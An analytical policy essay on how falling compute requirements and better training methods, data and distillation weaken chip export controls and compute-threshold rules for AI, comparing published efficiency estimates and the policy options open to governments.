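Anson Ho, lead author on both the 2024 study and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls 10× a year, counting all of training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He acknowledged that these numbers could easily change. The best guess is much faster than his 2024 estimate. As a check, he compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model that took about the same amount of compute to train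 and scores much better on a common benchmark. This comparison suggests only 2× to 5× a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5×–64× |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro scores, 2022–2025 | About 3.5× | None given |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running open-weight models, 2024–2025 | 3× | 1.54×–6.75× on one benchmark |
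| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks combined | 6× | 1×–50× |
| MIRI | Models that used the least compute, 2023–2025 | 16× (median), 60× (mean), 20× (forecast) | 2×–200× for the forecast |
| Anson Ho, Epoch AI | All training, by judgment | 10× | 2×–50× |

Other estimates are near the lower end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a 2024 study's estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of 2 to 6 a year, and says that the compute used in the largest training runs has meanwhile been growing by about 5× a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a factor of about 4 a year, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

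### Why the estimates disagree

Researchers have few models to compare over long periods because most leading developers keep their training compute secret and models soon score close to the maximum on benchmarks. The value of k in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is based on twelve Llama models. MIRI often fits its trend lines to only a handful of points, and for one capability level it estimated that the compute needed falls by about 30,000× a year.

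Epoch AI describes an even stranger case, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 performed similarly to xAI's Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the compute, about a month after Grok 4's release. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, since a fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of about 244 million times (5^12) in a year. Any method that starts from the first model to reach some level has this problem, because if that model used compute wastefully, later models look remarkably efficient.

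The statistical model in the 2024 study has a different weakness. It wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. If those with the largest training runs also have unusually good or bad methods, the model will overestimate or underestimate how much of the improvement came from compute. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) made a first-pass calculation that this could overstate the growth rate about ninefold. Applying that correction to the whole 3× a year would leave only about 1.1×. The comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b suggests faster progress than that, but the possible bias is still a good reason not to treat 3× as a safe minimum.

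The studies also count different kinds of training. *Pre-training* is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *Post-training* then teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, but much of the recent progress has come from post-training. By one estimate in Epoch AI's review, the first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and math benchmarks. Few companies publish how much compute they use in post-training, so nobody has a reliable yearly rate for its efficiency gains. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which shifts some of the computing from training to inference.

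Developers also tune their models to popular benchmarks. Epoch AI thinks this makes the estimates somewhat too high, but not by much, because the models improve at other tasks too.

The last source of disagreement is what to measure. MIRI measures *catch-up*, or how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing capability with less compute. *Frontier progress* is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models at a given amount of compute. Catch-up is probably faster, since followers know the goal is reachable and can copy the leader or train on its model's answers. Mertens and colleagues found a similar contrast. More compute explained 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models, but the least compute any major developer needed for a low score of 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years.

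A government needs the catch-up rate to estimate how long a limit will keep a developer from an existing capability. The estimate of 3× a year is probably too slow, since it leaves out post-training and mostly describes a period before developers could train on the output of strong models. A rate near 10× seems a better assumption, but the evidence is too weak to rule out 3× or 20×. No single rate will fit every developer. Mertens and colleagues estimate that some major developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small developers did. Efficiency also varied within companies. After allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th.

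### Better data

Much of what people call algorithmic progress may be progress in data. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), which Epoch AI considers the best case for that view. Developers once trained models on raw web pages, but they now filter those pages heavily and add *synthetic data*, which is text written by other models, often aimed at the tasks they want the new model to do well. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Millidge also saw signs that algorithms had begun to contribute more, for instance in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

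Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured how much better training text and better training recipes each reduce the compute needed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text came from the whole web, filtered by a program to keep the passages most likely to improve a model. Switching from the oldest text to the newest cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for switching from the oldest recipe to the newest.

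Using the newest text and the newest recipe together improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. That is much less than the 44× from multiplying their separate gains, and much slower than the usual estimates. Patel and Han suggest that the rate was slow because their models were too small to benefit from some improvements, and because they did not test synthetic data, new text written by experts or gains in post-training.

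Better data helps developers with few chips. The text in this experiment is public, and filtering helps small models most because they have little capacity to waste on bad text. Patel and Han think large models may do better with more text, even if its quality is lower. Forethought cites a paper that concludes it is best not to filter at all when there is enough compute. A small developer may still find it hard to keep improving its data, because filtering can only select from existing text, and the expert-written tasks that leading companies buy are expensive and mostly private.

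### Learning from stronger models

Distillation from a stronger model can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's language model BERT with about 3% of the training compute. But BERT was very small by today's standards, and broad capabilities are harder to transfer than a good score on one test.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines newer cases of distillation. Researchers distilled the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 into several smaller models. Matching the smaller models' scores without distillation would have taken several times as much pre-training compute for a science benchmark, and hundreds of times as much or more for a math benchmark. The open-weight model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. Epoch AI thinks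 distillation probably reduces the compute needed across a broad range of tasks by a factor of several, but doubts that the factor is as high as ten.

The savings from distillation shrink as the new model gets smaller. R1 answered 71.5% of the questions in the science benchmark correctly, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters answered 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion answered 33.8%. Distillation also can't replace all of a developer's own post-training, because reasoning models generally have to learn from their own trial and error too.

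Of all the sources of efficiency, distillation helps actors with few chips the most, because they can benefit from training runs too large for them to do themselves. It also doesn't take much text. About 4 billion *tokens* (short pieces of text) were enough to distill R1, and Epoch AI suggests that the Chinese developer MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. The usual figures for a follower's training compute leave out the compute used to train the stronger model, so they make the follower look more self-sufficient than it is. If the leading companies kept their best models to themselves, followers would have nothing new to distill, and the catch-up rate would probably fall.

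Followers can also copy methods. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, perhaps a tenth of what OpenAI had used for o1, the first reasoning model, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Large companies can also copy small ones, because they read the papers that small ones publish. Copiers still have to find out which methods work, and MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, both use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. A developer limited to 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in total would therefore have to keep its final run well below that, and would reach a given capability later than the formula suggests.

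### Methods that work better at scale

Some methods save more compute the larger the training run is. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) showed this for the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small Transformers and small LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, and compared how much compute each needed to predict text equally well. In an early version of the paper, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. In the current version, the advantage is 7.9 times for a fairly easy target and 29 times for a harder one.

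They then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training computation for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the methods they counted had made training about 3,360 times as efficient as with an LSTM, or about 2.1× a year since 2012. The Transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from accounted for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The many smaller improvements they tested in their own experiments added less than 10× in total. A developer that had stayed at 10^16 FLOP would have gained only about 20× from all of these methods, less than the 32× it could have expected from ten years of better chips.

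Part of the measured yearly gain in efficiency may come from larger training runs rather than new methods, and a developer that can't enlarge its runs would not get that part. Suppose developers had adopted the Transformer in 2017 and invented nothing afterward, but kept making their models larger. Their methods would still have seemed more efficient every year compared with an LSTM. Using figures from the early version of the paper, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers whose training runs kept growing, and about every 13 months (about 1.9× a year) for one that stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

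The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The experiments used tiny models, and Epoch AI calls extending the results by five orders of magnitude "heroic". The experiments also include no methods after 2023 and leave out post-training. Models improved a lot in the year before Epoch AI's review without much growth in training compute, so better data is a likelier cause of those gains than scale. Still, Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably also gives larger gains at larger scale, since a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before it can learn from its successes.

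Scale-dependence puts an actor at a disadvantage only if it has very few chips. A developer with 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP has almost 180 times the compute of the extrapolation's 2023 training run, so it would get nearly all the benefit of the Transformer and the other methods in the study. It would fall behind if the next big improvement worked well only above, say, 10^25 FLOP. A small developer would also struggle to discover such an improvement, because the new method might look no better than the old one in its own experiments.

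## Whether leverage survives more efficient algorithms

Better methods help developers with many chips as well as those with few. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an *access effect*, which lets more actors afford to train a model of a given quality, from a *performance effect*, which lets every actor train a better model for the same money. They count cheaper chips along with better algorithms, since both lower the cost of training. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

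The access effect is a problem for a government that wants to keep a particular capability away from someone. It matters less to a government that only wants its own developers to stay ahead, because those developers improve too.

### The same gap at a higher level

Suppose a leading developer can use 10^27 FLOP for a training run and a follower can use 10^25. New methods make both ten times as efficient each year, and neither buys more chips. The table gives their effective compute, which is the amount they would need to get the same results with today's methods.

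| | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^27 | 10^25 | 100× |
| After one year | 10^28 | 10^26 | 100× |
| After two years | 10^29 | 10^27 | 100× |

The leader stays 100 times ahead. But after a year the follower can train a model that used to take 10^26 FLOP, and after two years it can match the leader's original model. If the government wanted to prevent the follower from having a model that capable, it has failed, even though nobody smuggled any chips.

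Keeping chips from the follower still delays it. Suppose it could otherwise quadruple its compute every year. Its effective compute would then grow 40-fold a year, and it would match the leader's original model after ln 100 ÷ ln 40, or 1.25 years, instead of the two years it would need with no added compute. Withholding chips therefore delays it by nine months. If efficiency grew by only 3× a year, the delay would be 2.3 years (4.2 years instead of 1.9). A government therefore gains less time by withholding chips when algorithms improve faster.

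If the leader buys enough chips to quadruple its compute every year while the follower's stays the same, its compute advantage grows to 400-fold after one year and 1,600-fold after two. The follower still matches the original model in two years, because the leader's purchases don't change how many operations it takes to reach an old capability. But the follower would need 2.6 years to catch up with the model the leader trains a year from now. Real followers catch up faster because they can also train on the answers of a leader's models, which is partly why Chinese models trail by months rather than years.

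The value of a 100-fold advantage is less clear. Pilz and colleagues point out that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger model is hardly any more useful and followers catch up. In other fields, such as algorithmic trading, a tiny advantage can be worth a great deal.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) predicts that models trained on small budgets will approach the best ones in general, because each extra dollar of compute improves performance by less than the last. In a brief on this work, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) warns that current AI regulation focuses on restricting access to large-scale resources.

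Small gains on a test can make an agent much more useful. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish a 100-step job without a mistake about 37% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right will do so about 90% of the time. A follower could therefore nearly match the leader on a benchmark and still have a much less useful product.

### Why leading developers keep buying chips

Frontier developers don't act as if better algorithms could replace chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending was growing 4× a year, and OpenAI's 3×.

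That growth can't continue for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the two companies used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and their compute grew a third faster than the world's each year, they would be using about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If the leaders' growth slows while methods keep improving, followers will find it easier to keep up.

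Methods that work best at large scale, such as the Transformer, also help the leaders. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call these methods *compute-dependent* in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. Epoch AI reports that, in experiments, some of them barely helped small models or even made them worse.

But a developer may not need many chips to benefit. DeepSeek's V3 model, which was close to the frontier when it came out, took 2.788 million chip-hours to train on H800s. The November 2026 rule on remote access begins to apply at about 760 of these chips, which could have done V3's final training run in five months. The experiments beforehand would have required more computing power, but a lead in scale gives little protection if the necessary scale is this small.

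### Chips for running models

A government that controls chips can also limit how many copies of a model someone runs. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of AI compute at the end of 2025, could generate if they all ran the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. They could produce 20 billion tokens a second for fairly short requests, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000 tokens of input, which are typical of some AI agents, because the chips have to store and reread all that text.

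Epoch AI estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Demand was growing by about 10× a year and capacity by 3.4×, so demand relative to supply would roughly triple every year. If demand was already 4 billion tokens a second, the spare capacity would last only about 18 months, even if every request was short. For long requests, there may already be no spare capacity. The demand figures are very rough because they come from sources such as Google's total traffic and reports of how much AI some software engineers use.

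Agents are the main reason for the shortage. Quartz (2026) reports a Stanford finding that agentic coding uses about 1,000 times as many tokens as chat or ordinary reasoning about code. Efficiency has not reduced total spending, because usage is growing faster than costs are falling, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). This is an example of the *Jevons paradox*, in which people spend more on something overall as it gets cheaper because they use so much more of it.

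Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6× in the year before November 2026, while the chips' raw arithmetic speed grew only 2.6×. Epoch's measure of capacity also counts memory and communication between chips. Total processing performance (TPP) does not, so an export threshold based on TPP alone would miss much of this growth.

The memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once using frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If China had an eighth of that memory, roughly its share of AI compute at the end of 2025, it could run 4 to 21 million. Even with a model as good as the best American one, it would have far fewer agents to put to work. This shortage is a lasting form of leverage over a country's economy or army, though it hardly affects a hacker who needs ten agents. But the same estimate rises to billions of agents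 with efficient open models, so better methods also reduce the number of chips a country needs for a given workforce.

### Does algorithmic progress depend on chips?

If researchers need many chips to invent better methods, chip controls could slow the progress that weakens them. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), MIRI researcher Barnett tested this with 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Barnett used the paper behind each innovation to estimate how many operations its experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

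Most of the important ideas took little computing power to develop. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 running at 40% of full speed could perform in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which could be checked without a full training run. Some of these still needed many chips. ZeRO, which divides a model among chips, required hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

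Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under two strict limits. One capped total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and the other capped hardware at eight H100s. About half of the innovations would have been possible under each limit. He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, whose existing chips are enough for this work.

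The estimates include only the experiments in each published paper. They leave out failed attempts, later tests on larger models, post-training, and the secret methods of closed developers. On the other hand, researchers facing a cap would probably have designed experiments that used less compute. The compute used for a typical innovation was growing about 2.5× a year. If that continued, the median by 2028 would be 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, so a cap at that level might slow research. A country with hundreds of thousands of chips could still easily supply that much compute.

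Leading companies spend far more on research than these papers suggest. Epoch AI says most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025, and $2.7 billion on running its models. A country with few chips can therefore find some good methods, but it can't try as many as a country with more chips.

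Chips may matter more as AI does more of the research. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month in late 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A company with more chips could run more agents, which would be like having more researchers. But those agents would run a model that has already been trained, so a limit on training would not stop them from improving algorithms.

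### How limits on training could fail

Barnett's later paper, *The Closing Window*, asks what could leave governments unable to stop AI development if they decided they had to. He assumes they would use a treaty like MIRI's. These are his ratings for the developments that bear most directly on its limit on training compute:

| Development | How hard to reverse |
|---|---|
| More efficient algorithms | Almost impossible |
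| Training spread over many small clusters | Difficult |
| New kinds of AI, or more computing for each answer | Almost impossible |
| Public release of a dangerous model | Almost impossible |

As algorithms become more efficient, developers could train dangerous models without exceeding the legal compute limit, so governments would have to lower it. Developers could also train these models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train them.

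*Distributed training* allows the use of small clusters but does not reduce the total number of operations. Each cluster trains its own copy of the model and combines its results with the others after many steps rather than after every step, so an ordinary internet connection may be enough. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that reinforcement learning suits this arrangement because it requires fewer updates between machines.

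This would make it easier to evade the American rule on remote access by splitting one large training run among several providers. Ten rentals of just under 760 H100s each would supply about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days, before losses from slow connections, which is more than twice the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size, or having internet providers look for suspicious traffic. But a skilled operator might disguise the traffic, and lower limits would require inspecting many more buildings.

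A completely new and much more efficient kind of AI is a more speculative possibility. It would weaken training limits most, because governments couldn't use the estimates of yearly progress to work out how far to lower the limits.

Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point after which control becomes impossible, so he recommends acting early. That reasoning could justify almost any restriction, and MIRI already favors a halt. But the steps he proposes for now, such as tracking chips and improving ways to monitor them, would be much less burdensome than a halt and would also be useful for milder policies.

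### Why finished models escape

Controls on training no longer restrict a model once someone has trained it, because running a model takes much less hardware than training it. For each token, a model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter it uses. DeepSeek-V3 uses roughly 40 billion parameters at a time, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10^13 operations. Its final training run took about 4 × 10^24 operations, as many as 50 billion such answers.

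The number of chips needed to run a model depends mostly on memory. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, which take up about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one ordinary server with eight H100s can hold the model. Eight is half the number of chips that MIRI's draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities, although the draft also limits memory.

*The Closing Window* estimates that a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. A government also can't reliably get rid of a model by ordering its deletion. Developers save many copies during training, a thief may already have another, and no one knows how to prove to a rival country that none are left. If the developer has published the weights, thousands of people may have downloaded them. Chip controls can then limit how widely people use the model, but they can't prevent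 all use.

### Is compute a good measure of danger?

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that governments should never have treated training compute as a measure of military danger, because some militarily useful models need far less of it than frontier models do. Ukraine's military runs models with only millions of parameters on small Nvidia computers about a fourteenth as powerful as one of the company's data center chips. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun helps models find radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers.

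They also blame compute thresholds for unstable policy. The US government never defined which uses of AI it was trying to prevent, so it could approve H200 sales without showing that any danger had gone away. They would define weaponization by a system's intended use and capabilities, and test whether it can do tasks such as designing a toxic molecule or writing a working cyberattack. If a test showed that a system running on mid-range chips could do such a task, the Commerce Department would have to update its chip thresholds.

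The Ukrainian example shows that chip controls can't keep useful military AI from an adversary. The controls may still work against general-purpose models, which need far more compute and can help with many kinds of attack. Gupta and Reddie accept that compute still matters. Their criticism of the policy is stronger, because BIS seems to have set its 2026 limit to fit chips that were already on sale.

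Computer scientist Sara Hooker makes a related objection to fixed thresholds, which Ansari quotes her as calling "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The risk from a given amount of compute keeps changing, partly because developers can improve a model after its main training. Adapting an existing model usually takes less than 1% of its pre-training compute. Developers can also reuse parts of other models or enlarge an existing one.

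This is a good reason not to treat a model below the threshold as safe, but a weaker reason to abandon thresholds, because officials can still use them to decide which few developers to look at first. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) defends them as a first filter, while noting that neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked American one covers inference compute.

### More computing for each answer

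*Inference scaling* means improving a model's answers by using more computing for each one. The model can reason for longer, or produce many answers and choose the best. In Ansari's example, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers at once might need only 10^24 if extra computing during answering makes up the difference. The model would then fall below the EU's threshold.

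*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* uses a simple model in which halving the training compute and doubling the inference compute leaves performance unchanged. A developer that cuts its training compute by 99% this way needs 100 times as much inference compute for every answer. The table applies this to an answer that normally takes 8 × 10^13 operations, with H100s running at 40% of full speed.

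| Use | Normal answers | Answers with 100 times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.2 seconds on one H100 | 20 seconds on one H100 |
| A billion answers a day | About 2,300 H100s | About 230,000 H100s |

These figures are optimistic, because chips often run more slowly than this when generating an answer, and the trade probably holds only up to a point. But they show that inference scaling helps small users more than large ones. Someone who wants help with one cyberattack can easily wait 20 seconds, so a training limit becomes less effective against them. A company that serves a whole country would need a hundred times as many chips, which would give a government that controls chips more leverage over it.

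A regulator could try to count both kinds of compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a score of this form:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

Here a and b are weights for how much each kind of compute improves performance. The limit would be hard to apply because training compute is fixed when training ends, while users decide later how much inference to pay for. The same model could be under the limit for one customer and over it for another, and nobody could count how much inference people run on a downloaded copy.

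### What governments could do instead

The most obvious response is to lower the compute thresholds as algorithms improve. Suppose a government wants to restrict a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The table shows how many H100s it would take to reach that capability in a 90-day training run, and therefore how small a cluster the government would have to watch.

| Years from now | If efficiency grows 3× a year | If it grows 10× a year |
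|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 11,000 | 3,200 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 320 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 32 |

Few organizations can assemble 32,000 H100s, but 32 of them fit in four servers. A government could lower its threshold to 32 chips without interfering in any AI company's decisions, but it would then have to supervise universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses, most of which have no interest in building a dangerous model.

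*The Closing Window* proposes making this easier by restricting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encouraging them to rent from large cloud companies, which would keep the chips in a few big data centers. This would require little of AI developers, but it would make everyone else more dependent on firms like Amazon and Microsoft. It also wouldn't affect the chips that small buyers already own.

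Governments could monitor inference as well as training. Ansari reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict how people use models, and finds that fifteen already have a basis in commercial technology. They work best when the company running the model cooperates. None would be adequate against a state that ran the model itself and wanted to deceive inspectors. Anyone with the weights can also remove safeguards built into the model by training it further.

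Monitoring use is much harder to reconcile with leaving companies alone. A cloud provider can report how many chips a customer rents without reading the customer's work. But somebody has to examine users' questions to find out whether they are asking a model for help with a weapon, and that will usually be the AI company. The government would be telling the company what to look for and whom to refuse, and would learn a good deal about private users.

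Restricting research, as MIRI's draft treaty would, could slow efficiency gains, but it would give governments power over the people who develop AI. Barnett thinks governments would need to restrict research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Because there are few leading researchers, a secret program that recruited many of them would be easy to notice. But researchers could move to countries that refused to take part, and states might not admit inspectors to classified programs. Restrictions on researchers would also be much less effective if AI systems could do the research.

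The last option is to regulate developers directly. Pilz and colleagues argue that developers with the most compute will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, so governments should require them to test for these and share what they find. *The Closing Window* suggests reporting on capabilities and incidents, whistleblower protection, and perhaps permanent inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. These measures would abandon the aim of leaving companies alone, although owners would keep their shares and most of their freedom over products. They would also apply only to companies that the government can regulate.

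Direct regulation is most useful while only a few developers have a capability. If a leading company finds that its new model can break into a common type of software, the government can have the company use the model to find the flaws and warn the software's makers, who can then fix the flaws before weaker developers catch up. Withholding chips from those developers gives the makers more time, perhaps nine months in the example of the leader and the follower. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a much better model may not find a defense against some biological weapons. Extra time would then be worth much less.
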